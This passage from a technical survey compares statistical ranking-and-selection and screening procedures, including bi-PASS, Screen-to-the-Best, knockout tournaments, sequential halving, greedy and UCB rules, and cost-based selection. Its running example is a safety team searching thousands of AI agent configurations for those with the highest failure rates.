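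Good selection requires only a small change to the elimination rule. The permitted lead grows by (δ − λ) per run instead of shrinking by λ, so candidates close to the leader tend to stay until the end. In the 3,249-candidate problem, this raised the number of runs by about 3%, from 404,000 to 418,000. That problem had only 21 candidates within δ of the best, and the increase could be much larger in a problem with many candidates near the top.

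Zhong and colleagues compared this version with the Good Selection Procedure, using 50 first runs for both and average batches of 100 for the latter:

| Candidates | Processors | Parallel Paulson: time | Parallel Paulson: runs | Good Selection Procedure: time | Good Selection Procedure: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 48 | 18 s | 0.42 million | 23 s | 0.47 million |
| 57,624 | 48 | 447 s | 10.8 million | 465 s | 10.8 million |
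| 1,016,127 | 96 | 8,920 s | 403 million | 9,380 s | 428 million |

The advantage is clear only for the smallest problem. In the largest problem, the new rule cut the total comparison time across all processors from 5,770 seconds to 30, but the runs took about 800,000 seconds, so the saving barely reduced the total computing time.

### When each design wins

The tournament is the better choice when there are 100,000 candidates or more, many of them hard to separate, and the best is likely to lead by δ. It is also better with fewer candidates if processors communicate slowly or if common random numbers produce a strong correlation. Each processor should have many candidates, so that the final Rinott stage stays small.

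The parallel Paulson procedure is better when the user needs a guarantee of good selection, or when a few strong candidates can quickly eliminate many weak ones. It needs runs that are short or similar in length, and a reliable connection between the master and the workers.

The example with 101 risky configurations out of 6,000 fits the second description. With known variances, the good-selection version of Paulson's procedure would need at most about 2.4 million runs. A tournament with two configurations per match would need roughly 3.3 million and would guarantee only correct selection. If shared task instances gave a correlation of 0.5, the tournament would need about 1.7 million runs, but its guarantee would probably not apply because so many configurations are close to the riskiest.

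## Should one look for the single best candidate or keep every good one?

The procedures described so far all select a single candidate. If 101 of 6,000 configurations fail about 35% of the time, such a procedure picks one and drops the other 100, although a safety team would probably want to fix them all. Pei, Nelson and Hunter (2018), in *A New Framework for Parallel Ranking & Selection Using an Adaptive Standard*, argue that correct selection is often the wrong goal for very large sets. They propose limiting the share of good candidates that a procedure wrongly drops.

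A guarantee of correct selection covers all k candidates jointly, so the number of runs needed per candidate rises with k. If the guarantee instead applies to each candidate separately, such as "each good candidate has at most a 5% chance of dropping out", the number of runs per candidate need not rise with k, provided that the test of one candidate does not involve the others.

### Testing each candidate against a standard

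A test of this kind needs a standard, μ*, which is a fixed value that separates good candidates from the rest. A candidate is good if its true mean is at least μ*. After n runs, it drops out if its total score is below nμ* by more than

σ²√[(t + 1)(c + log(t + 1))], where t = n/σ².

Pei and colleagues took this limit from Fan and colleagues' 2016 procedure, which has no indifference zone. The limit grows slightly faster than the typical random swings of the total, so the chance that a good candidate ever crosses it is at most α, however long the experiment runs. A candidate below the standard falls behind in proportion to n and eventually crosses it. If the variance is known and α is 5%, c = 6 is large enough.

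If the standard is a failure rate of 15%, a configuration that fails 10% of the time drops out after about 530 runs, whether there are 6,000 configurations or a million. If the team wanted 95% confidence of keeping every good configuration, it would have to divide the 5% chance of error among all the configurations. The same configuration would then drop out after about 1,180 runs in a set of 6,000, and after about 1,560 in a set of a million.

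The expected false elimination rate is the expected number of good candidates that ever drop out, divided by the number of good candidates. It stays below α for any k:

1. Each good candidate drops out with probability at most α.
2. The expected number of good candidates that drop out is the sum of these probabilities, so with g good candidates it is at most gα.
3. Dividing by g gives a rate of at most α.

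The candidates' results need not be independent, because expected values add up either way.

Comparison with a fixed standard is also easy to run in parallel, because no worker needs another worker's results. In Pei and colleagues' Parallel Survivor Selection, the master gives the next candidate in the queue to any free worker. The worker carries out a batch of runs, checks the total after each one and reports back. If the candidate survives, it returns to the end of the queue. Only one worker at a time runs a given candidate, which avoids the bias towards quick runs.

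The procedure has no natural end, because good candidates will probably never drop out. It stops when the budget runs out, and the set may still contain some candidates below the standard.

### Learning the standard

Users often have no fixed standard, so Parallel Adaptive Survivor Selection estimates one during the experiment. This standard can be the mean of the best candidate, or of the b-th best if the user wants to keep the top b. It can also be set to keep every candidate above a known value, plus the b best even if some of them fall below it.

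Pei and colleagues prove that if a moving standard never rises above its target and eventually converges to it, the test keeps the false elimination rate below α and, with an unlimited budget, eliminates every candidate below the target. The rate stays below α because a standard that is too low for a while only makes the test more lenient.

In bi-PASS, the bisection version, the target is the best candidate's mean, and the standard is the average of the survivors' current sample means. Each time candidates well below the standard drop out, the standard rises. In the 2018 test, 10,000 candidates had true means of √1, √2 and so on up to √10,000 = 100, which average about 67. Once the candidates below 67 are gone, the average is 84, and after the next round it is 92. The last survivor can never drop out, because the standard is then its own sample mean.

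A real learned standard is itself noisy and can rise above its target by chance. The 2018 paper proves that the best candidate still drops out with probability at most α, but only for a simplified version with three assumptions:

- Results are normally distributed, and all candidates share one known variance.
- All candidates always have the same number of runs, and the master updates the standard after every round.
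- Candidates that have dropped out continue to run and to count towards the standard.

Under these assumptions, the difference between the best candidate's score and the average score in a round has a positive mean and a variance of σ²(k − 1)/k. This variance is slightly less than the σ² in a comparison with a fixed standard, so the same limit is safe.

The third assumption matters most. In the actual procedure, candidates with unlucky results are eliminated first, so the survivors' averages tend to overstate their true means, which raises the standard. *Parallel Adaptive Survivor Selection* (Pei, Nelson and Hunter, 2024) proves further small-sample and asymptotic properties. The proofs in the 2020 technical report of the same title still required all survivors to have equal numbers of runs, as Pei, Nelson and Hunter (2020) acknowledge in *Evaluation of bi-PASS for Parallel Simulation Optimization*.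 They expect unequal numbers to matter little when k is large, because the standard then averages a very large number of runs.

A more practical weakness is that the average can be a poor standard. In the example with 101 risky configurations, the average failure rate is 10.4%, and the other 5,899 are only 0.4 points below it. Most of them would need tens of thousands of runs each to drop out. With a fixed standard of 20%, about 120 runs each would be enough. Zhao, Gatica and Eckman (2023), in *Screening Simulated Systems for Optimization*, found that bi-PASS does well when most candidates are clearly inferior, but the means in their tests were spread over a range rather than forming one large cluster.

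### How well the learned standard worked

Pei and colleagues tested bi-PASS on 10,000 candidates with α = 0.5%, using a simulated parallel computer with 100 workers. They compared it with Parallel Survivor Selection, which was given the true mean of the best candidate as its standard. The difference between the two shows how much performance bi-PASS loses by having to learn the standard. They ran 100 trials in each of 24 settings, which varied in noise, batch size, time limit and initial queue order.

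In these 2,400 trials, bi-PASS never eliminated the best candidate, and the version with the known standard did so once. An error rate of exactly 0.5% would have produced about 12 such errors, so both were more cautious than necessary. The average numbers of survivors, for a variance of 1, were:

| Time limit, in runs per candidate if all workers stay busy | Batch size | Initial order | Survivors: learned standard | Survivors: known standard |
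|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Either | 14 | 7 |
| 200 | 100 | Worst first | 132 | 113 |
| 200 | 100 | Best first | 5,710 | 170 |
| 2,000 | 10 or 100 | Either | 5 | 2.5 |
| 20,000 | 10 or 100 | Either | 2 | 1 |

Learning the standard usually doubled the number of survivors. The exception was when large batches were combined with a short time limit and a queue that started with the best candidates. The first batch of 100 runs per candidate took half the available time. The strong candidates then took full batches again while the weak ones waited at the back of the queue and kept the average low. Each candidate was also tested against the standard it had last received from the master, which could be out of date. The problem disappeared when the time limit was ten times as long.

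Pei and colleagues chose the two orders as extremes, and a real queue would probably be in mixed order. Still, a team with a small budget should use small batches, which add little time when each run takes minutes.

In 2020, Pei and colleagues ran bi-PASS on 101 real processors and compared it with the Good Selection Procedure and with Screen-to-the-Best, a 2001 method that runs all candidates equally often and then compares every pair once. They used two test problems. The first was to choose among 22,500 inventory policies, with about the same number of runs for each procedure. The second was to choose among 216,600 designs for a production line. For this one, they stopped once every surviving design had at least 100 runs, and they left out the Good Selection Procedure's final Rinott stage.

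| Problem | Procedure | Survivors | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | bi-PASS | 8 | 1.2 million | 46 s |
| Inventory | Good Selection Procedure | 1 | 1.2 million | 75 s |
| Inventory | Screen-to-the-Best | 215 | 1.2 million | 515 s |
| Production line | bi-PASS | 2,280 | 3.9 million | 5,100 s |
| Production line | Good Selection Procedure, no Rinott stage | 3,100 | 5.7 million | 12,100 s |

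None of the procedures made an error in ten trials per problem, but ten error-free trials are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. The times also favour bi-PASS somewhat. Pei and colleagues programmed a version of the Good Selection Procedure in which workers wait for one another, which they note may have slowed it down.

In one trial on the inventory problem, bi-PASS eliminated all but 68 policies with the first half of its runs and only 63 more with the second half. Eliminations slow down because the standard is an average. When two candidates are left, the standard lies halfway between them, so the weaker one is only half as far below the standard as it is below the best. Eliminating it therefore takes about four times as many runs as it would if it were compared directly with the best. Also, each survivor occupies only one worker at a time, so with eight survivors more than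 90 workers are idle. Pei and colleagues conclude that bi-PASS may not be the right procedure for the final phase.

In the largest published application of the method, reported in the 2024 article, Pei and colleagues used only 21 processors for a problem with more than 1.1 million candidates. Ni and colleagues used 1,024 processors in their tests on a production-line problem of similar size.

### What a set of survivors can promise

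Zhao and colleagues compare four promises for a set of survivors. Here a good candidate is one whose mean is within δ of the best, and δ may be zero. From strongest to weakest, the promises are:

- All kept: with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains every good candidate.
- Each kept: every good candidate has a probability of at least 1 − α of being in the set.
- Expected false elimination rate: on average, at most a share α of the good candidates is missing.
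- One kept: with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains at least one good candidate.

Suppose that all 101 risky configurations count as good and α is 5%. A procedure that keeps each one with exactly 95% probability loses about five on average. If the losses are independent, it keeps all 101 less than 1% of the time. A limit on the expected false elimination rate would allow a procedure to lose the same five configurations every time, perhaps because they share a scaffold that makes their failures hard to detect. The weakest guarantee would allow it to lose 100 of the 101.

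Parallel Survivor Selection in fact keeps the second promise, since the proof limits the error for each good candidate separately.

If only one candidate is good, all four guarantees are the same, and the expected false elimination rate is the chance of losing the best candidate. So when bi-PASS is used to find a unique best candidate, its guarantee about that candidate is as strong as the others. It saves runs by testing the candidate against one standard instead of k − 1 rivals, and by not guaranteeing that all the other candidates will be eliminated.

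Screen-to-the-Best shows what happens without a standard. It keeps each good candidate with probability 1 − α, but it has to allow for errors in k − 1 comparisons, so its cost still grows with k. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, candidate i drops out if its average plus δ is below that of some candidate j by more than

q√(Sᵢ²/n + Sⱼ²/n),

where n is the number of runs per candidate and q is a constant from Student's t-distribution that depends on k, n and α. A simpler version, Decoupled Screen-to-the-Best, replaces the square root with the sum of the two standard errors, Sᵢ/√n + Sⱼ/√n. It can then calculate an upper and a lower limit for each candidate and drop those whose upper limit plus δ is below the highest lower limit. As in the parallel version of Paulson's procedure, two passes through the list are enough.

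Suppose each of the 6,000 configurations is run 400 times with δ = 0, and the leader fails in 30% of its runs and another configuration in 10%. Screen-to-the-Best permits a gap of about 12 points between them, and the decoupled version permits about 16.5. Strengthening the guarantee from "each kept" to "all kept" raises the decoupled version's gap only to about 17 points, equivalent to roughly 7% more runs. In the earlier example with a known standard, the same change more than doubled the number of runs. A team that has no standard and screens only once may as well choose the stronger guarantee.

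The decoupled version can also serve as a quick first pass before Screen-to-the-Best. It never drops a candidate that Screen-to-the-Best would keep, so using both on the same data gives the same final set as Screen-to-the-Best alone. With 100,000 candidates on one processor, adding the first pass cut comparison time from 38 to 20 seconds.

None of the four guarantees limits the number of bad candidates in the set, and a procedure that never dropped a candidate would satisfy them all. A few procedures instead guarantee that the set contains only good candidates, but Zhao and colleagues warn that such a set has a real chance of being empty.

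### Screening for more than the highest mean

*One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) extends screening to other definitions of a good candidate. A candidate might be acceptable if it has the best mean among those that meet a constraint. For example, a safety team could look for the highest failure rate among configurations that complete at least half of their tasks, since few people would use the others. With several measures of performance, a candidate might be acceptable if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

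The method is "one-shot" because it works on data that the user has already collected. It has two steps:

1. Use the data to build a confidence region, a range of possible true values for all candidates together that contains the actual values with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Keep a candidate if at least one set of values in this region would make it acceptable.

If the region contains the actual values, every truly acceptable candidate passes the second step, because those values make it acceptable. The region contains them with probability at least 1 − α, so the method keeps all acceptable candidates with at least that probability. If the guarantee only has to hold for each acceptable candidate separately, rather than for all of them together, the method can use a different region for each candidate, which usually leaves fewer survivors.

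Zhao and Eckman recommend building the region from separate intervals for each candidate. Each worker can then screen its own group and send only the survivors to the master, and the final set is the same as if one processor had screened all the candidates.

The intervals need not assume a normal distribution. For scores of 0 and 1, an exact binomial interval avoids variance estimates of zero. With an overall α of 5% across 6,000 configurations, a configuration with no failures in 50 runs still has an upper limit of about 21% on its failure rate.

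The method also works while data are still coming in, if the intervals hold at all times simultaneously. Such intervals are wider, but the user can stop at any point and still have a valid set. Zhao and Eckman's example for normally distributed results requires the user to set a maximum number of runs per candidate beforehand.

Zhao and Eckman tested the one-shot method on 1,001 ways to distribute 20 waiting spaces in a queueing network. They ran each design 50 times and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. When the goal was the lowest idle rate among designs with an average waiting time of at most 7.5, the method left between 51 and 58 designs on average, depending on the shape of the region, and kept the best design every time. For comparison, they adapted an existing heuristic based on resampling the data. It left only 12 designs but kept the best one in 95 of the 1,000 repetitions.

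The second test looked for the 72 Pareto-optimal designs among the 1,001. The method again kept all 72 every time, but it kept about 740 designs in total. A much slower sequential method, stopped early, still kept 677. Many designs were so close to optimal that 50 runs could not distinguish them from the optimal ones.

### When a single winner is better

A set of 740 surviving configurations may be of little use, because if an engineer needs half an hour to read the transcripts for each one, the whole set would take 370 hours. Zhao and colleagues call the underlying problem an "impossible triangle", in which a user can fix at most two of the confidence level, the number of runs and the size of the set. A procedure that selects a single winner fixes the size at one, so at a given confidence level it has to keep running until it has enough data. A screening procedure with a fixed number of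 runs may return almost every configuration.

Some decisions also require choosing only one option, such as which production line to build, and any good option will do. In the inventory problem, 57 policies were within one dollar of the best. The Good Selection Procedure picked one of them in all ten trials, although it found the best policy in only two. *Ranking-and-Selection with Multiple Correct Answers and Non-Answerable Estimates* (Wang and You, 2026) presents a fixed-precision framework in which several answers can be correct and the procedure needs to return just one of them.

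A user can also combine screening and selection, as the Good Selection Procedure does with its elimination and Rinott stages. In general, the first stage only has to keep at least one good candidate, which is the weakest of the four guarantees. If the second stage uses new runs, the confidence levels multiply, so two stages at 97.5% give about 95% overall. If both stages allow a tolerance, they add up to the overall tolerance δ.

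Reusing the first-stage data would save runs, but some candidates survive that stage partly by luck, so the survivors' averages are too high. The 2001 procedure that combined Screen-to-the-Best with a Rinott stage reuses the data. To keep its guarantee, it needs the larger Rinott constant for the original number of candidates.

The second stage can take many runs when the survivors are nearly equal. If screening left only the 101 configurations that fail about 35% of the time, a Rinott stage with new runs, 97.5% confidence and δ at 5 points would take roughly 220,000 runs to pick one. A team that plans to fix all 101 would gain almost nothing from those runs. They would be worthwhile for a team that can study only one configuration in depth and needs assurance that its failure rate is within 5 points of the highest.

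## What is the best use of a fixed number of runs?

A team screening AI configurations usually knows its computing budget and deadline before it knows how close together the failure rates are. Comparing all pairs of 6,000 configurations could take 9.5 million runs, or about 158,000 processor-hours at one minute per run. A team that can afford 300,000 runs has 50 per configuration.

The simplest plan is to run every configuration 50 times and pick the one with the most failures. Suppose one of 6,000 configurations fails 35% of the time and all the others fail 10% of the time. The riskiest one will fail 17 or 18 times on average, while the highest count among the other 5,999 will typically be 14 or 15. The team then picks the riskiest one about 81% of the time. With 600,000 configurations and 50 runs each, that chance drops to about 50%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the set grows.

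Li and colleagues call a fixed-budget procedure sample optimal if it avoids this decline, meaning that for some constant c, a budget of ck runs keeps the probability of correct selection above a fixed positive level, however large k becomes. They assume that the best candidate's lead does not shrink as k grows. As explained earlier, no procedure can achieve this with a budget that grows more slowly than k. The definition is lenient, since a procedure that is right 10% of the time can meet it. Under a stricter property, consistency, the user can reach any desired probability of correct selection, such as 95%, by choosing a large enough c.

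When Hong and colleagues reviewed the field, they listed whether such fixed-budget procedures exist as an open question. Several now exist, and they work in quite different ways.

### Tournaments and halving

*Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems* answered the question in 2022 with a knockout tournament. Candidates meet in random pairs, as in the fixed-precision tournament, but each match has a preset length, and the candidate with the higher average goes through. In the simplest version, round r gets a share of

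r/2^(r + 1)

of the budget, which is a quarter in each of the first two rounds, 3/16 in the third and 1/8 in the fourth. The field halves each time, so the runs per surviving candidate go up. With 300,000 runs for 6,000 configurations, each configuration gets 12 runs in the first round, 25 in the second, 37 in the third and 50 in the fourth.

This steady increase makes the tournament sample optimal. If matches in round r give each candidate rc/4 runs, the chance that the best candidate loses its match is at most e^(−ϱr), where ϱ = cδ²/(8v) and v is an upper limit on the variance of the difference between two candidates' results. Hong, Jiang and Zhong, in *Online Supplement of the Paper “Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems”*, show that the chance of surviving every round is then at least

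e^(−π²/(6ϱ)),

whatever the number of rounds. The bound does not contain k, but it is too loose for planning. In the example with failure rates of 35% and 10%, it comes to about 26%, while multiplying the actual chances of winning each match gives about 92%. If the riskiest configuration leads by only 5 points, the actual chance is below 10%.

For good selection, the tournament divides the tolerance δ among the rounds, as the fixed-precision version does. It also uses a budget rule that increases the runs per candidate faster. The extra runs make up for the smaller tolerance in later rounds, so a budget proportional to k is still enough.

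Sequential halving (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) is the related method from the bandit literature. For k candidates, it splits the budget equally over log₂ k rounds, rounded up. In each round it runs all survivors equally often and then drops the half with the lower averages. With a large field, it needs about half as many runs as separate matches to reach the same error. In a match, the opponent's average may be high by chance, so the noise in both averages matters. Sequential halving instead compares the best candidate with the median of the field, which hardly varies by chance when the field is large, so only the noise in the candidate's own average matters.

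The drawback is that each configuration gets few runs in the early rounds. With 6,000 configurations, there are 13 rounds of about 23,000 runs, so each configuration gets three runs in the first round, while each of the two finalists gets more than 11,000 in the last. After three runs, 73% of the ordinary configurations have no failures, and there is a 27% chance that the riskiest one has none either. Even if the procedure breaks ties at random, it drops the riskiest configuration in the first round about 19% of the time. For rare failures, the team should move some of the budget from the late rounds to the first.

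Nobody has proved that sequential halving is sample optimal. Its first round gives each candidate c/log₂ k runs, which slowly shrinks as k grows, although at 50 runs per candidate it would fall below one only for sets larger than 2⁵⁰. A modified version from 2023 does have a proof. Each survivor of round ℓ gets

(c/81) × (16/9)^(ℓ − 1) × ℓ

runs, so the procedure needs at least 81 runs per candidate to start. At 100 per candidate, it drops half of the field after a single run each.

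### Always running the current leader

Li and colleagues found that the greedy procedure, which seems naive, is also sample optimal. It runs every candidate once, then gives each further run to the candidate with the highest average so far. At the end, it selects the candidate with the highest average.

One experiment compared the greedy procedure with optimal computing budget allocation, probably the best-known fixed-budget procedure, on sets of 4 to 4,096 candidates. The best candidate was 0.2 standard deviations better than all the others, and the budget was 100 runs per candidate. As the sets grew, the probability of correct selection fell towards zero for optimal computing budget allocation but levelled off at about 25% for the greedy procedure.

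To see why, suppose first that the best candidate has no noise, so its average always equals its true mean. Another candidate may lead for a while through luck. Each time it leads, it gets another run, and its average moves towards its lower true mean. Once its average drops below the best candidate's mean, that candidate never gets another run. The procedure picks the best candidate if the averages of all the others have dropped below the best candidate's mean before the budget runs out.

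The number of runs this takes varies a lot from one candidate to the next, but the total over thousands of candidates is predictable. For normally distributed results, a candidate's average takes

C(x) = exp(Σ Φ(−x√n)/n)

runs, on average, to fall below a level x standard deviations above its true mean. The sum is over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The total is therefore about C(x) times k. A tournament limits the number of comparisons the best candidate has to survive. The greedy procedure compares it with everyone, but it only has to pay for the sum of their lucky streaks, and that sum grows in proportion to k.

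In reality the best candidate's average also fluctuates. Let L be a level between the best candidate's mean μ₁ and the others' mean μ₂, with every candidate having standard deviation σ. The best candidate's average stays above L forever with probability 1/C((μ₁ − L)/σ). If it stays above L, a budget slightly above C((L − μ₂)/σ) runs per candidate is enough to bring all the others below L. A larger budget lets the user set L closer to μ₂, so the best candidate's average can fall further without reaching L.

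But L cannot go below μ₂. If the best candidate's first result is worse than the others' true mean, each of the others has some chance of keeping its average above that result forever, and among thousands some will. The probability of correct selection can therefore never exceed 1/C((μ₁ − μ₂)/σ), however large the budget, so the greedy procedure is not consistent, although it is sample optimal. With a lead of 0.2 standard deviations the limit is 25%, which matches the test.

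Suppose a run scores 1 if the configuration fails and 0 if it doesn't. About 600 of the 6,000 configurations fail on their first run, and their averages stay above zero however many harmless runs follow. A configuration that doesn't fail on its first run has an average of zero, which is always lower than theirs, so the greedy procedure never runs it again. The riskiest configuration fails only 35% of the time, so the procedure misses it at least 65% of the time.

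### Exploring first

The repair is to give every candidate n₀ runs before the greedy phase starts. Li and colleagues prove that this explore-first greedy procedure is both sample optimal and consistent. As n₀ grows, a long run of bad luck for the best candidate becomes less and less likely. The greedy phase also becomes cheaper. It needs at most

e^(−κn₀)/(1 − e^(−κ)), where κ = (L − μ₂)²/(2σ²),

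runs per candidate, which shrinks exponentially with n₀.

Suppose the team spends 40 of its 50 runs per configuration on exploration and sets L to 17.5%. The riskiest configuration's average then has about a 98% chance of staying above L from its 40th run onwards. The others need fewer than ten further runs each, on average, to fall below L. The procedure therefore succeeds about 98% of the time, compared with 81% for 50 runs each and 92% for the tournament. This comparison covers only one pattern of failure rates, but it shows how much a short greedy phase can improve on an equal division of runs. The extra runs go to the few ordinary configurations whose averages were high by chance after exploration, which are the only ones that could cause a mistake.

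Published tests support dividing the budget between exploration and greedy selection. With 8,192 candidates and 80% of the budget in exploration, the probability of correct selection rose above 90% as the budget grew from 100 to 800 runs per candidate, while the plain greedy procedure hardly improved. At 200 runs per candidate, results were nearly as good as possible with anywhere from 50% to 80% of the budget in exploration, even in the hardest case, but much worse with 100%.

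Equal exploration still wastes runs on candidates that are clearly inferior. An enhanced version begins with a short seeding phase, ranks the candidates by their averages and divides them into groups, each twice as large as the one above it. Every group then gets the same share of the exploration budget, so a candidate in a small top group gets far more runs. In one comparison, Li and colleagues used 11 groups, with 20% of the budget for seeding, 70% for exploration and 10% for the greedy phase. With these settings, the safety team would give about 6,500 exploratory runs to each of the top two configurations and six to each one in the bottom half. The ranking would depend on ten seeding runs per configuration, which is risky when failures are rare. Fewer groups would spread the runs more evenly.

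### When near-best candidates multiply

These results assume that the best candidate's lead over the others does not shrink as k grows. If the top candidates get closer in performance, the chance of picking the best one can fall to zero. Li and colleagues consider good selection a more meaningful goal in that case, and they prove that the greedy procedures stay sample optimal for it as long as the number of good candidates has an upper limit.

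If that number keeps growing, the proof no longer holds. The expected time until a candidate's average reaches its lowest point is infinite, so there is no simple limit on how many runs the good candidates take from one another. Li and colleagues tested two cases with δ = 0.05, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 runs per candidate. When the number of good candidates grew with the square root of k, the probability of good selection approached 1. When 5% of all candidates were good, it levelled off at about 97%. In the second case, the good candidates probably used up runs that the procedure needed to expose bad candidates with lucky results, even though having more good candidates should make the task easier.

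This is a mild problem for a safety team. Even if reworded prompts multiplied the near-best configurations, the team would still select a good one nearly every time in a test like this. But the runs spent telling the near-best configurations apart would be of little use if the team did not care which was the riskiest.

### How the procedures compare

Li and colleagues tested all these methods on the production-line problem at four sizes, from 3,249 to 41,624 candidates, and repeated each test 500 times. The table gives results for the smallest and largest sizes with 100 runs per candidate. A selection is good if the selected design's throughput is within 0.01 of the best.

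| Procedure | Correct: 3,249 candidates | Correct: 41,624 candidates | Good: 3,249 candidates | Good: 41,624 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 40% | 40% | 94% | 71% |
| Tournament with seeding | 46% | 47% | 95% | 80% |
| Sequential halving | 63% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| Modified sequential halving | 61% | 65% | 100% | 97% |
| Explore-first greedy | 38% | 30% | 89% | 58% |
| Explore-first greedy with seeding | 59% | 63% | 100% | 92% |

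Correct selection is rare because the runner-up is less than 0.005 behind the best. Sequential halving did best overall, although it has no proof of sample optimality. It also did best with a small budget. With 30 runs for each of 41,624 candidates, it made a good selection 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the seeded greedy procedure and 64% for the plain tournament.

Which procedure does best depends on the problem. In another test, with up to 65,536 candidates whose means were spread evenly over a fixed range and whose variances were largest near the top, the seeded greedy procedure beat sequential halving. The order could also change when each run is scored 0 or 1. Each measurement of a production line is an average over 50 jobs, so even a few runs give some information about a design, while three attempts by an AI agent usually give very little information about a failure rate of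 10%. None of these tests used rare events.

### Outcomes with extreme values

A team might score each run by the damage done, such as hours of repair work, instead of by whether it failed. Most runs would then score zero and a few would score very high. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, because extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. With thousands of candidates and a limited number of runs each, some candidates will almost certainly have an extreme result that distorts their averages.

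Li, Fan and Hong (2025), in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, study upper-confidence-bound rules for this case. These rules give the next run to the candidate with the highest value of

average + f(n),

where n is the number of runs the candidate has had and f(n) is a bonus that shrinks to zero as n grows. The bonus gives a candidate with few runs another chance after a bad start. One version, UCB-E, uses f(n) = √(a/n) for a constant a. With no bonus at all, the rule makes the same choices as the greedy procedure. At the end, the procedure selects the candidate with the most runs, not the one with the highest average.

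This way of selecting makes the proof short. Any other candidate gets no more runs once its bound falls below the lowest value that the best candidate's bound ever reaches. If the budget is more than twice the total number of runs that the other candidates need to fall that low, the best candidate must get more runs than all of them together. The proof does not depend on the shape of the distributions. Li and colleagues show that the total the other candidates need grows only in proportion to k if the best candidate's lead does not shrink and the variances have a common upper limit.

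They also prove a result for one pattern in which the lead does shrink. If the i-th candidate is (i/k)^β behind the best and β is below 1/2, a suitable bonus still keeps the probability of correct selection above a positive level. The number of runs needed to rule out a candidate is roughly proportional to one over the square of its gap, so when β is 1/2 or more, the total over all candidates grows faster than k.

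The guarantees are numerically weak. In the main experiments the lead was 0.1 and the variance about 1, for which the theorem's lower bound on the probability of correct selection is below 10⁻⁷¹. Measured performance was far better. Li and colleagues tested 32 to 32,768 candidates with three heavy-tailed or skewed distributions, repeating each test 500 times. In the hardest arrangement of means, with 100 runs per candidate and lognormal results, UCB-E's rate of correct selection stayed above 50% for every number of candidates tested. The greedy procedure's rate was much lower but did not fall to zero.

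UCB1, the classic bandit rule, did fall towards zero. Its bonus for each candidate is √(2 log N/n), where n is the number of runs of that candidate and N is the total across all candidates. Every run of one candidate therefore raises the bonus of all the others, so the procedure keeps returning to candidates that already look poor. That makes sense for a gambler who plays indefinitely, but with thousands of candidates it spreads a fixed number of runs too evenly. A team that takes a bandit rule from a software library should check whether the bonus depends on the total number of runs across all candidates.

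### Keeping all the workers busy

The tournament is the easiest of these methods to run in parallel. As in the fixed-precision version, each processor holds its own tournament. Hong and colleagues give each processor an equal share of the budget, including a preset number of extra runs for its local winner. With 48 processors and 300,000 runs, each processor would have 125 configurations and seven rounds, and its winner would get 195 extra runs. With 1,000 processors, each local winner would get only 75 extra runs.

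Sequential halving has to collect all the averages after every round. With 6,000 configurations, it pauses 13 times, which is acceptable when a round takes hours, as long as no single attempt can delay the rest for long.

The greedy phase is harder, because only one candidate is due for a run at any moment. Li and colleagues have all workers run the current leader at the same time, with one or more runs per worker, and update the ranking after each batch. They tested this on 11,774 production-line designs with 100 runs per candidate:

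| Workers | Runs per worker in each batch | Time | Share of processor time spent on runs | Good selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 108 s | 84% | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 19 s | 46% | 96% |
| 40 | 1 | 13 s | 17% | 92% |
| 40 | 10 | 3.2 s | 67% | 95% |

With 40 workers and one run each, the greedy phase took 11 of the 13 seconds, although it used only a tenth of the runs. Nearly all of that time was spent on messages. Larger batches removed most of the delay, and even batches of 400 runs did not noticeably reduce accuracy. A candidate that becomes the leader usually needs many more runs, so giving it several hundred at once wastes little.

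With AI agents, the delay would come from slow attempts instead. If attempt durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, the slowest of 48 attempts takes about four and a half minutes on average. A greedy phase of 30,000 runs in batches of 48 would then take about 46 hours, compared with 10 hours if no worker waited.

Li and colleagues also offer a version in which workers don't wait for one another. As soon as a worker is free, it starts on whichever candidate is leading. They tested this version on 41,624 candidates with 40 workers, adding a random delay to every run. When each worker did ten runs at a time, the workers spent 99% of the greedy phase on runs, compared with 80% when they waited for one another.

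The random delays in this test were unrelated to the results, but in an AI test they might be related. The bias towards quick runs would then be worst here, because all the workers are often running the same candidate. If failures were slow, the workers would move on from a risky leader too early. The late results would correct its average, but only after the procedure had used runs on the wrong candidates. Waiting for each batch to finish avoids this problem.

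For the upper-confidence-bound rules there is no parallel version yet. Li and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Letting the stakes set the number of runs

A budget of 300,000 runs is usually a number that somebody chose, as is an error rate of 5%. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that neither should be the starting point. They ask whether an experimenter should accept the same error rate when a run costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000. In their approach, the user states what a run costs and what a wrong choice costs, in the same unit. The procedure then minimizes the expected sum of the two:

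cost of the runs + expected loss from not selecting the best.

The idea goes back to work on hypothesis tests in the 1960s. Earlier versions for simulation and clinical trials were Bayesian, that is, they started from a probability distribution for the unknown means. Chick and colleagues add one-stage and two-stage procedures that work without such a distribution, and a sequential rule of thumb.

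Their simplest example has two options. One is known to be worth 0. The other has an unknown value θ, and each run measures it with a standard deviation of 100,000. Before any runs, θ is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of about 44,700. Choosing blindly would lose 17,841 on average compared with knowing the truth. After τ runs at a cost of c each, the expected total cost is

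cτ + 17,841 × [1 − √(τ/(τ + 5))].

At a cost of 1 per run, the best number of runs is about 207, which leaves about a 5% chance of picking the wrong option. At a cost of 100 per run, the best number is only 17 or 18, about a twelfth as many, and the chance of a wrong choice is 16%. The costs determine both the budget and the error rate, so the user doesn't have to set either.

A safety team would need to quantify the harm of overlooking the riskiest configuration, though not necessarily in money. Chick and colleagues point out that the designers of a clinical trial could weigh the patients who get the worse treatment during the trial against those who would get it afterwards if the trial led to the wrong choice. A safety team could estimate how many harmful incidents a wrong choice would cause in deployment, but it would still have to decide how much computing time to spend to prevent one.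 If the team also has to show a regulator a fixed error rate, this approach will not be enough, because the resulting error rate may be higher than the regulator allows.

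## Can results for one configuration tell us about others?

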